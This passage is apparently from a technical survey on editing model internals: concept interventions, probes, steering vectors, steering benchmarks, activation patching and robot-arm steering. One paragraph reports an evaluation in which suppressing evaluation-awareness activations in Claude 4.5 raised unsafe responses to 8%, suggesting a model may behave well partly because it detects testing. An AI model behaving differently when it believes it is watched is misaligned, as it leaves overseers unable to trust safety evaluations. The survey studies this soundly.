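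They then edited the grammatical reading of ambiguous sentences in a version of BERT trained to answer questions. For example, they gave it "The girl saw the boy with the telescope" and asked who had the telescope. In their tests, edits through standard probes had small or erratic effects on the answers, which earlier work had taken as a sign that the model didn't use grammatical structure. Edits through dropout probes had clearly larger effects in the intended direction, even though these probes predicted the structure less accurately. Shafran and Geva's restricted probes were likewise less accurate but more useful for editing.

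An unchanged output can therefore mean that the network doesn't use the concept, or that it uses a different copy from the one the probe found. In two other versions of BERT, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed the predictions by more than 1% at any dropout rate. Those models probably don't use the structure, although the lack of an effect doesn't prove it.

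### Concept Layers

Training a probe requires examples with concept labels. *Concept Layers* (Bidusa and Markovitch, 2025) avoids the labels by using the language model's own representation of each concept's name or description. The method runs that text through the first part of the model, h, and scales the resulting vector to length 1. The vectors for all the concepts form the rows of a matrix M. For an input with activations z, each entry of Mz measures how strongly z points towards one concept.

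The Concept Layer computes concept readings Mz from the activations z, then uses the pseudo-inverse M⁺ to turn them back into activations, so z is replaced with M⁺Mz. A user intervenes by changing the readings before M⁺ is applied. If no concept vector is a linear combination of the others, this makes the smallest change to the rebuilt activations that gives the new readings. It therefore solves, for a linear probe that needs no training, the problem that Laguna and colleagues approximate with λ.

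The concepts come from Wikipedia's category graph, which serves as an ontology, or hierarchy of topics. A search starts from broad categories and favours subcategories along which the activations for a set of texts vary more. No one has to select the concepts by hand, but the search doesn't take into account what a user might want to edit. The 100 concepts for restaurant and business reviews include "Potato museums" as well as "Economy" and "Cuisine".

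Rebuilding 384 activations from 100 readings loses information, so Bidusa and Markovitch retrain the layers after the cut to imitate the original model. They call this "welding". The network is therefore no longer the original one, although later edits leave the weights alone. The losses were small in their test model, a six-layer sentence encoder:

| | News topics | Reviews | Encyclopedia topics |
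|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original model | 91.6% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Accuracy with one Concept Layer | 91.9% | 90.8% | 98.3% |
| Same answer as the original model | 95.9% | 94.4% | 98.8% |

These figures are for layers with concepts chosen for each task and a newly trained classifier on top. Reusing the original model's classifier lowered accuracy by up to 1.3 points.

There is much less evidence for interventions. Bidusa and Markovitch imagine a user who doesn't care about prices, and lower the "Economy" reading before the model classifies a review as positive or negative. They give three examples of reviews that complain about cost and are reclassified from negative to positive.

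Turning down one reading may not remove all the information about prices, because concepts overlap. Suppose the vector for "Economy" is (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for "Trade", also on the list, is (1, 0). Activations of (1, 1) then give readings of 1.4 for "Economy" and 1 for "Trade". If the user halves "Economy" to 0.7, the layer rebuilds the activations as (1, 0.125), and the reading for "Trade" is still 1. Any information about prices that the model takes from the "Trade" direction remains after the edit.

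The three examples also don't show that the edit is specific to prices. An edit that made the classifier more likely to label any review positive could have produced the same three switches, and Bidusa and Markovitch don't report how many complaints about bad food or slow service also switched to positive.

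## Steering language models by adding or removing directions

To steer a language model, a user picks a direction in activation space, called the steering vector, and software adds it to the model's activations or removes it from them while the model generates text. Unlike an edit through a probe, steering doesn't involve searching for activations that produce the concept values the user wants. People mostly use steering to change the topic, tone or style of a model's answers.

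### Three edits to the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for each one. Most layers compute an update and add it to this vector, so a running total passes from the first layer to the last. Researchers call this total the residual stream, and *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the layers as reading from it and writing to it. A vector that someone adds to the stream stays in the total unless a later layer counteracts it.

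Information moves only forward through the text. In "The bar closes at 4", the activations for "bar" can't depend on "closes". An edit at one token can therefore affect that token and later ones, but not earlier ones.

Let h be the residual stream at one token and v the steering vector. There are three common edits:

- **Adding a direction:** h′ = h + αv, where α is the strength.
- **Projecting out a direction:** h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v, which removes the part of h that lies along v.
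- **Clamping a feature:** h′ = h + (α − z)d, where z is the feature's current value, α the value it should have, and d the feature's direction.

With h = (1, 2) and v = (0, 1), adding 3v gives (1, 5), and projecting out v gives (1, 0).

The features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from the list. The rebuilt vector is never exact, so Jørgensen and Hansen record the error, set one feature to α, rebuild the vector from the changed list and add the error back. Because the rebuilding step is linear, this clamping adds (α − z)d to the original vector, where z is the feature's original value and d is its direction. The size of the addition therefore depends on how active the feature already is.

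Suppose an SAE has a feature with direction v whose value is simply the second activation. The edits then affect two tokens as follows:

| Edit | Token with h = (1, 2) | Token with h = (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Add 3v | (1, 5) | (1, 7) |
| Clamp the feature to 5 | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
| Project out v | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Clamp the feature to 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The last two rows agree only because the example is so simple. A real SAE uses different weights to compute a feature's value and to rebuild the vector, so setting the feature to zero can leave part of its direction in h.

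### Where the direction comes from

The most common choice for v is the mean difference (see the previous section) between activations on examples that show a concept and on examples that don't. If the first group has activations (1, 4) and (3, 6) and the second has (1, 1) and (3, 1), the averages are (2, 5) and (2, 1). The difference is (0, 4), or (0, 1) after scaling to length 1. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) uses 72 responses that mention a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and 72 ordinary responses.

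It turns out to matter a lot which activations go into the averages. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, kept the way of adding v fixed and changed only the text and the token positions from which they built it. To make a model use emojis, for instance, they could take activations from an instruction to use emojis followed by a question, from the same text with an emoji-filled answer, or from the answer alone. They could also use only the last token or average over all of them. An attempt counted as a success if the steered response showed the target behaviour and was still readable. Averaged over three models and four kinds of target, the success rates were:

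| Source text | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Answers full of emojis are the worst source of vectors for steering a model to use emojis. Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour. They tested this on tasks such as giving the opposite of a word, where the computation is largely finished once the answer appears. Vectors taken just before the answer steered the model far better than vectors from text that already contained it.

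Those activations also encode things unrelated to the target, such as the wording of the question. Ye and colleagues remove these by "tail subtraction". To steer towards dogs, they show the model an instruction and some examples about dogs, followed by the unfinished answer "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". They then run the unfinished exchange without the dog material and subtract its activations. With averaged vectors, tail subtraction had a success rate of 86.3% on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 60.1% for ordinary subtraction of negative examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 54.6% and 34.8%.

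These figures are each vector's best results from a search over layers and strengths, so anyone who must fix the settings in advance should expect lower ones. The main ranking of sources still held when Ye and colleagues chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another.

### Success and coherence

Steering a model strongly enough will get almost any word into its output, but it may damage the rest of the text. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in an early common test of steering methods.

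To compare methods that work differently, Bhalla and colleagues wrote each as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns activations x into readable features z, the user changes z, and the decoder turns the changed z back into activations. SAEs already have both parts. For the logit lens, the encoder is the model's output matrix, which converts activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, so each feature is a token. The tuned lens first applies a learned linear transformation. Neither lens had a decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues built one from the pseudo-inverse of the encoder. Probes can have a decoder too, but in practice the researchers added the probe's weights directly to x, as with a steering vector.

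The test used ten topics, including coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" Intervention success was the share of outputs that contained the topic word. To measure coherence, a language model rated the outputs' grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt, and its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94. Values of α are not comparable across methods, so the test compared edits by their relative size, ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖.

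The logit lens got the topic into about 50% of outputs and the tuned lens into about 60%, with the text staying almost as coherent as unedited text. SAEs, probes and steering vectors did worse, and none of the five methods worked as well as asking the model to talk about the topic. At high strengths, all five made the model repeat itself, as in a favourite song called "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga".

This test counts words, which gave the lenses an advantage because their features are words. Pushing towards the token "coffee" is a direct way to get an output containing "coffee". For the same reason, Bhalla and colleagues had no way to use the logit lens to make a model answer in French. The probes all classified their test sentences perfectly, but many had apparently learned incidental features of those sentences. Bad labels hurt the SAE results, since a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes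 responded to beans.

No steering method did well across models on more abstract targets such as religion, gendered language and French, and prompting was generally better. One SAE edit for religion made the model output "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim".

### AxBench and the benchmarks after it

AxBench covers 500 concepts, on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model gives every response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean, 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), which is zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent response that clearly includes the concept but barely addresses the instruction scores 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. Wu and colleagues choose the steering strength for each concept using half of the instructions and score it on the other half.

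They also measured how well each method detects the concept in text, using AUROC. The table gives averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection, 0 to 1 | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of further training | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

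Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction by training it both to detect the concept and to make the model write the example responses.

Steering with the mean difference scored 0.239 on average. The smallest possible score above zero is 1, so at least 76% of the responses scored zero, which means they failed completely on at least one of the concept, the instruction and fluency. The probe detects concepts as well as the mean difference does but steers much worse, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that good directions for reading a concept differ from good directions for changing the output.

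The mean difference may score low partly because of how AxBench builds it. For its positive examples, AxBench averages activations over the tokens of finished responses that already contain the concept, which is close to the weakest source in Ye and colleagues' comparison. Nobody seems to have rerun AxBench with vectors from just before the behaviour, so it's unclear how much of the gap this would close.

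*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) is one of two replies to the SAE result. SAE features have no names, so AxBench relied on labels written by language models. The paper instead selects features by an "output score", which measures how a feature affects the model's output. This nearly tripled the SAE score on AxBench. On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, SAE features scored highest among methods that edit activations, and on another they reached 90.7% of the best method's score.

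Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels by matching each feature to the user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", whose posts it picked out best on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, though still below prompting. The comparison somewhat favors SAEs because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags. The features therefore determined which concepts were tested, whereas a user with a particular concept in mind may find no feature for it. Prompting also scored higher on these simpler concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

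Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared how prompting and steering change a model's activations. They ran the same response through a model with and without an instruction, such as one to flatter the user, and took the difference in activations at each token. The instruction shifted the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same αv at every token.

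Their replacement lets the strength depend on the token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

With w = (0, 1), b = −3 and α = 3, the token with h = (1, 2) is unchanged, while (1, 4) becomes (1, 7). Training adjusts w, b and v either to reproduce the activations that the instruction caused or to make the prompted response likely. The best versions compared favourably with prompting on AxBench.

That comparison leaves out most of what steering might damage. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two Gemma models. Besides fluency and relevance, they measured side effects on knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias and truthfulness, among others. They also compared the methods at several strengths rather than one. No method that edits activations expressed the concept more strongly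 than prompting without causing larger side effects overall. On the larger model, a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's method that edits every layer raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the side-effect measures. When the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, the responses usually still expressed the concept, but relevance and fluency suffered more.

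Prompting has remained the better default since 2024, at least for models of this size. The gap could be wider for larger models. In AxBench, prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while steering with the mean difference stayed at 0.24, but two models are weak evidence of a trend. Steering does let users set its strength to any value, including values that push a concept further than a prompt does.

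### Predicting whether steering will work

Finding a good strength usually takes a lot of compute, because it involves generating complete responses at many strengths and having another model evaluate them. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead predict the result of steering from the first few tokens.

They first generated 1.4 million steered responses from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge model classified each response as "understeering" if the concept was missing, "oversteering" if the response no longer addressed the prompt coherently, and successful steering if it included the concept and still answered the prompt. For a question about machine learning and the concept "contains emojis", understeering would produce a plain answer, oversteering an endless row of emojis, and successful steering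 an answer with a few emojis.

As the strength rises, responses go from understeered to successful to oversteered. The range of strengths that works varies a lot between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. For some concepts, the range is so narrow that responses go almost directly from understeered to oversteered. Across all the strengths tried, only 11% to 23% of responses succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters were harder to steer than personas or topics.

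The predictor, SteerBoost, works in four steps:

1. Generate the first few tokens with steering.
2. Run the same tokens through the model once without steering.
3. Compare the two sets of activations, h̃ and h, at up to four token positions and seven layers.
4. Feed the comparisons to a classifier made of many small decision trees, which outputs a probability for each outcome.

Using identical tokens in both runs isolates the effect of steering. The comparisons include how far the activations moved (‖h̃ − h‖), how closely that movement aligns with the steering vector v (cos(h̃ − h, v)), and how closely the steered activations align with v (cos(h̃, v)). The classifier also receives the steering strength, the length of v, and the changes in these measures from token to token.

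At the layer where the software adds αv, the movement is exactly αv, so its direction carries no information there, but later layers transform it in varying ways. The two measures of alignment with v contributed most to the predictions, more than the size of the movement, and the first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the total contribution.

Fan and colleagues report accuracy as macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and weights the three outcomes equally. For mean-difference vectors, it was about 0.80 on new prompts with familiar concepts and 0.72 on 30 concepts absent from training. For probe vectors, it was 0.68 to 0.74 on familiar concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on the absent ones. The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of oversteered responses. Its typical mistake was to classify successes as understeering, which it did for 20% to 37% of them.

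That is accurate enough to guide a search. The software ranks the strengths by predicted success, then generates complete responses in that order until one works. With at most 20 attempts per prompt, this search found a working strength about 98% as often as trying all 45 did, while generating about 11% as many tokens. When no strength works for a prompt, the search only saves some of the effort of finding that out.

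### Activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that prompting and steering almost surely put a model in different internal states, even when both make it write about coffee. A function from prompts to activations is surjective if every point in the activation space is the output for some prompt.

A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has a finite number of possible prompts, which produce a finite number of points in a continuous space. Intuitively, moving one of those points by αv will almost never land it exactly on another.

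Researchers compute v from the model's own activations, so the proof has to rule out the possibility that steering one prompt's activation with v produces another's natural activation. For two prompts, let g(Θ) be the squared distance between the steered activation for one and the natural activation for the other, where Θ is the model's weights. If the network is built from suitable functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero, which a random draw of weights hits with probability zero. Mishra and colleagues therefore only need to find one set of weights for which g is above zero.

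They do this for mean-difference vectors built from at least two examples on each side, and give a similar argument for random vectors. If someone deliberately chooses v so that the activations match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

The result assumes that the network's nonlinear functions are real-analytic, which is true of common ones such as GELU but not of max(0, x). It also assumes that the weights start from an ordinary random draw and go through a finite number of training steps. Finally, it treats activations as exact real numbers, while computers store them with limited precision, so it doesn't strictly rule out an exact match in a real model.

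The theorem doesn't cover near matches, a larger gap that Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. Suppose steering moves the activations to (1, 5) and some prompt produces (1.01, 4.99). Under the theorem, this isn't a match, although the rest of the network would probably compute nearly the same output from both. The theorem also applies to a steering strength of one billionth, which would have no noticeable effect. It therefore can't show that no prompt can produce a steered *behaviour*, even though Mishra and colleagues sometimes describe it that way.

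Their experiments bear more directly on near matches. SipIt, an algorithm that tries every token in the vocabulary at each position, recovered the original prompts from natural activations. With steered activations, it found no match even for the first token. The closest tokens mostly reproduced the original prompt, which gave an ordinary unsteered answer. But this search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, and people usually change a model's behaviour by adding an instruction, which makes the prompt longer. Other searches, including one that optimised the prompt automatically, also failed to reproduce the steered activations. All the experiments used models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

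Heyman and Vandeputte's results support the same conclusion for ordinary steering, because it applies a constant change at every token and instructions do not. Their own method trains the edit to approximate the state a prompt produces, so how closely steering can match prompting depends partly on the type of steering.

The distinction matters when people use steering to find out how a model would behave on ordinary input. Mishra and colleagues mention that Anthropic tested Claude 4.5 while suppressing activations linked to the model's awareness that it is being evaluated. Unsafe responses rose from close to zero in standard tests to 8% in one trial with a particular steering vector. The model may behave well partly because it detects the test, or the edit may have put it into a state it would never enter in use. Testing random vectors of the same size would help, because an equally large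 rise would favour the second explanation.

### Adjusting the strength during a task

The right strength can also change during a task, which is easiest to see with robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. It is built on a language model, so the same edits apply. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered one such model, OpenVLA, by setting ten neurons associated with motion to a chosen value. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the residual stream, in proportion to its activation, so this is much like clamping ten features.

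The aim was to make the arm move higher or faster while it completed its task. When the arm puts a mug in a microwave, extra height helps it clear obstacles on the way but makes it hit the top of the microwave at the door, so a fixed value can't work at both points.

Babu and colleagues therefore measure the arm's height or speed at each step and adjust the strength accordingly, which makes the control "closed-loop". If eₜ is the target minus the current value at step t, their first controller sets

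αₜ = 4eₜ + 0.5(e₀ + … + eₜ) + (eₜ − eₜ₋₁)

and limits the result to between 0 and 20. The first term responds to the current error, the second to errors that persist, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. For successive errors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the strength is 0.8 + 0.55 − 0.2 = 1.15. This is a PID controller, a standard device in engineering. The second controller is a small network trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards both for moving higher or faster and for completing the task.

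Averaged over four sets of simulated tasks, the results were:

| Control | Tasks completed, steering height | Tasks completed, steering speed | Average speed when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 71.4% | 71.4% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed at 10 | 71.3% | 57.9% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed at 20 | 27.4% | 1.9% | 12.3 cm/s |
| PID controller | 71.0% | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Trained controller | 73.9% | 76.1% | 14.2 cm/s |

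A high fixed strength ruins the task without raising the average speed. The case for the controllers is also weaker than it looks from their completion rates. The target was 30 cm/s, but neither controller noticeably changed the average speed from its unsteered value. Babu and colleagues prefer a measure that counts only fast movement, but the controllers barely changed that either, while the fixed strength of 20 raised it. On these tasks, the controllers seem to have preserved success largely because they had little effect on the movement.

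A second benchmark, BridgeData V2, gives better evidence. The trained controller raised the average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the completion rate from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed strength of 20 reached 25.2 cm/s but completed only 14.9% of tasks. Some of the trained controller's gain in completion may not come from adjusting the strength well, because Babu and colleagues trained a separate controller for each task and rewarded it for completing that task.

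Fixed settings can work when the purpose of steering is to complete the task. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (Miao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) records a robot model's activations in successful and failed attempts, and computes a matrix C that preserves directions prominent in the successes but not in the failures, and shrinks the others. It then replaces the activations h with (1 − β)h + βCh, where β is a fixed strength between 0 and 1. If C keeps the first activation and halves the second, then at β = 1 it turns (1, 2) into (1, 1) and (1, 4) into (1, 2). The size of the edit depends on the activations, even though β stays the same throughout the task.

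With 15 recorded attempts per task, this raised the average completion rate by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 40 on real robots. It also outperformed adding a single direction and steering with SAE features. Miao and colleagues used partly trained models for two of the three simulated benchmarks because fully trained ones failed too rarely to supply examples of failure. The gains on those two may not carry over to fully trained models, although the method did help such models on the third benchmark.

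## Positive and negative interventions

A positive intervention asserts or strengthens a concept or feature, and a negative intervention denies, weakens or removes one. For example, a doctor intervenes positively by setting the predicted concept "bone spur" to present. A steering vector can push a concept into a model's output or out of it, depending on the sign of its strength.

### Direction and correctness

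The direction of an edit doesn't determine whether the new value is true. If a model detects dots on unmarked skin and a user sets "dots" to absent, the intervention is negative and correct. All four combinations can occur:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The model misses a bone spur, and a doctor sets it to present | A user enters "black wings" for a bird with brown wings |
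| Negative | The model detects dots on unmarked skin, and a user sets them to absent | A user can't see a bird's black wings and sets "black wings" to absent |

Where the studies described here use "positive" and "negative", the words refer to direction, not to whether an intervention is accurate or helpful. For example, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call the vectors for "present" and "absent" a concept's positive and negative embeddings. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (Huang, Lai and Yue, 2025, revised 2026) and *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) both use "correct" and "incorrect" for edits that enter true and false concept values.

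*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) studies how a language model chooses verb forms. It uses "negative intervention" for an edit that makes the model treat a verb as outside a relative clause. This negative edit is correct for "laughs" in "The pilot that the guards admire laughs", because the verb is outside the clause. In up to 30% of the sentences where the model had preferred the wrong verb form, the edit switched its preference to the right one.

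Whether an intervention is positive or negative also depends on how people name the concept. Asserting "normal joint space" is the same as denying "joint space narrowing". Changing a bird's wings from brown to black takes a negative edit to "brown wings" and a positive edit to "black wings".

A person may make an incorrect edit on purpose, to test whether a model uses a concept. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a model that predicts an image of a scene from a set of concepts. In one test, the scene contained moka pots and no pan. Setting "moka pot" to absent made the pots fade from the predicted image, and setting "pan" to present made a pan appear. Both values were false, but the changes in the image showed that the model used these concepts to produce it.

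### Subtracting a concept

Weakening a concept can promote tokens that the concept normally suppresses. In the language model that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes, the output layer is linear, so each active concept raises the scores of some tokens and lowers the scores of others. Suppose a publishing concept adds 2 to the score of "journal" and subtracts 1 from the score of "breakpoints". Subtracting the concept lowers the score of "journal" by 2, as intended, but also raises the score of "breakpoints" by 1. The paper reports that subtracting a concept about academic and commercial publishing promoted "breakpoints" and "problem".

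The fix is to subtract max(0, a) instead of a, where a is the concept's contribution to a token's score. "Journal" still falls by 2, while "breakpoints" doesn't change. The intervention also includes a negative edit to the model's activations at an earlier stage.

Simply reversing a steering vector's sign can still suppress the concept itself. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) took vectors trained to add concepts and, without further training, applied them with negative strengths on prompts rewritten to elicit those concepts. The vectors suppressed the concepts. The test measured suppression as 2 minus the AxBench concept score, so it didn't measure whether unrelated words became more likely.

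### Testing necessity and sufficiency

Researchers studying how a network works remove a component to test whether it is necessary for an output, and strengthen or restore it to test whether it is sufficient.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains both tests with a pair of prompts. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". To test necessity, researchers run the Colosseum prompt and replace one component's activations with those from the Louvre run (noising). If the model no longer answers "Rome", the component was necessary. To test sufficiency, they run the Louvre prompt and insert the component's activations from the Colosseum run (denoising). If the model now answers "Rome", the component was sufficient to restore that answer.

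Removal can mislead when components are redundant. Suppose a network answers "Rome" if either of two components, A₁ or A₂, is active, and both are. Removing A₁ changes nothing because A₂ is still active, and removing A₂ alone changes nothing because A₁ is. A researcher who tests them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Restoring either one in a run where both are inactive brings "Rome" back. If the answer requires both components, the tests give the opposite results:

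| The answer depends on | Removing one from an intact run | Restoring one in a run where both are inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Either component (OR) | No change | Answer returns |
| Both components (AND) | Answer lost | No change |
| Their sum (ADDER) | Answer weakens | Answer partly returns |

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this pattern to classify the connections inside a language model. A connection found only by noising belongs to an AND, one found only by denoising belongs to an OR, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER.

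Removing components one after another, without restoring them, gives a different wrong result. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives an example of a search that discards a component whenever its removal leaves the output unchanged. Removing A₁ changes nothing, so the search discards it. Removing A₂ then destroys the answer, so the search identifies A₂ alone as responsible. If it had started with A₂, it would have identified A₁ alone instead.

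Real language models behave similarly. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", certain attention heads (components that move information between tokens) supply the name "Mary". When researchers disable one of these heads, backup heads that don't normally do this take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. Disabling the head would then reveal only about 30% of its contribution, which is usually still enough to notice.

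A removal test can also miss a component that is nearly inactive on the test input. According to *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), the effect of removing component i depends on βᵢαᵢ, and the effect of patching in its value from another input depends on βᵢδᵢ. αᵢ is the component's current value, δᵢ is the other value minus the current one, and βᵢ reflects how strongly the output depends on the component. If βᵢ is 1, the current value is 0.1 and the other value is 3, removal changes the output by 0.1 and patching changes it by 2.9. Without further assumptions, the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other.

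Sufficiency tests also have a weakness, because a component's restored value includes the effects of earlier computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because the neuron's restored value already includes the head's effect. Someone who ran only this test would miss the head, but would find it by noising.

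*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model trained on proteins, tests sufficiency more strictly. It sets every component outside the proposed mechanism to zero, then checks whether the remaining components still produce the behaviour. This test uses only negative edits, so whether an edit is positive or negative doesn't always determine what it tests.

### Strengthening concepts in images

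Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested positive and negative interventions on one image classifier. The model computes concept values for the image and for the name of each class, and sets negative values to zero. To score a class, it multiplies each concept's two values, adds up the five largest products, and scales the sum by the lengths of the two lists of values. It predicts the class with the highest score.

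Their positive edit adds the same amount, sδ, to the image's value for every concept labelled as present. The unit δ is large, since only a tenth of the model's positive concept values exceed it. They compared three strengths with two harsher edits on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard dataset of everyday objects and animals:

| Edit | Accuracy | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
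|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – |
| Add 0.5δ to labelled concepts | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| Add δ | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% |
| Add 2δ | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% |
| Set all unlabelled concepts to zero | 50.73% | 26.96% | 43.96% |
| Replace every value with 1 or 0 | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% |

Making the mild edit four times stronger corrected somewhat more errors but spoiled more than six times as many right answers as the mild edit had. Accuracy fell below its starting point because the model had started with over four right answers for every error. A likely reason for the damage is that adding the same large amount to every labelled concept obscures the differences between the values the model had computed. On birds, the mild edit raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16%, and the strongest lowered it to 71.74%.

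To test whether the gain depended on strengthening the right concepts, Shi and colleagues shuffled which concepts received the mild boost, keeping the number of boosted concepts per image and the overall frequencies the same. The shuffled boost is in effect a mostly incorrect positive intervention. It lowered accuracy slightly below the unedited model's on ImageNet, to 81.08%, and by far more on birds, to 53.54%.

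The gain from the correct boost may still overstate what a person could achieve. The concept labels came from an object detector, which checked each training image only for concepts listed under the image's true class. If Shi and colleagues labelled the test images the same way, the set of boosted concepts contained information about the true class. Shuffling removes both this information and the information about what is in the picture, so the control can't show how much of the gain came from each.

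One example of a negative edit involves a photo that the model classified as a barbershop because of the concept "a sign that says barbershop". The photo shows no such sign, and setting the concept to zero corrects the prediction. However, the edit changes the concept values for the class name, not those for the photo, so it removes the sign from the model's description of barbershops. Unless the user reverses it, the edit will also affect later photos, including those with a real sign.

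Shi and colleagues also tested necessity and sufficiency by removing or keeping the concepts that contributed most to each prediction. Removing the top three lowered ImageNet accuracy to 12.87%, compared with 47.80% for three random contributing concepts. Keeping only the top three preserved 79.16% accuracy, compared with 54.91% for three random ones. Setting most concepts to zero is therefore not harmful in itself, as long as the important ones remain. They attribute the poor results of their harsher edits partly to the detector, which misses some concepts that are present. Both of those edits treat the missed concepts as absent, and replacing every value with 1 or 0 also discards how strongly the model had detected each concept.

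### When zero means "unknown"

People can make the same mistake as the detector. A user who can't see a bird's wings may enter 0 for "black wings" to mean "I can't tell". The label predictor then receives the same 0 as it would for a bird with clearly brown wings.

Shin and colleagues measured how much interventions can increase error, using bird photos for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so there was nothing to correct. The simulated user followed a common practice of entering 0 for concepts that weren't visible, and the error kept rising as the user edited more concepts, to more than seven times its original level.

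A model can correctly predict the colour of a hidden wing because the labels describe the species, and the model can infer the species' wing colour from the rest of the bird. Entering 0 ("absent") replaces that correct prediction with a false value. A user who can't see the wings should keep the model's prediction, and enter 0 only after seeing that the wings are another colour.

The meaning of zero also depends on what kind of number the user is editing. A probability of 0 means that the concept is certainly absent, but a logit of 0 means a probability of 50%, which is much closer to "unknown". A logit that means "absent" must be lower, such as the one from Koh and colleagues' percentile rule. Shi and colleagues' model treats negative values as zero, so a clearly absent concept and a merely doubtful one can both contribute nothing.

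Zero has no special meaning for an ordinary activation. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to replace the activation with its average over a dataset, but they prefer to use values from a run on another prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score responses, also warns that zeroing gives the rest of the network unusual inputs. A drop in performance after zeroing may be partly due to those inputs rather than the loss of the component.

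### Entering false values on purpose

Researchers sometimes deliberately enter incorrect concept values to test how much a model relies on its concepts. If the answer depends on these values, incorrect ones should make it worse and correct ones should improve it. Both should have less effect if information can reach the answer without passing through the concepts.

Huang and colleagues ran this test on birds, celebrity faces and animals. They compared a plain CBM, a CEM and their own model, which is a plain CBM with a training penalty that encourages the image filters in one layer to form groups that respond together. On birds, true concept values improved their model's accuracy almost as much as the plain CBM's, and more than the CEM's. When every concept value was false, their model lost more accuracy than the CEM. The results on the other datasets were similar.

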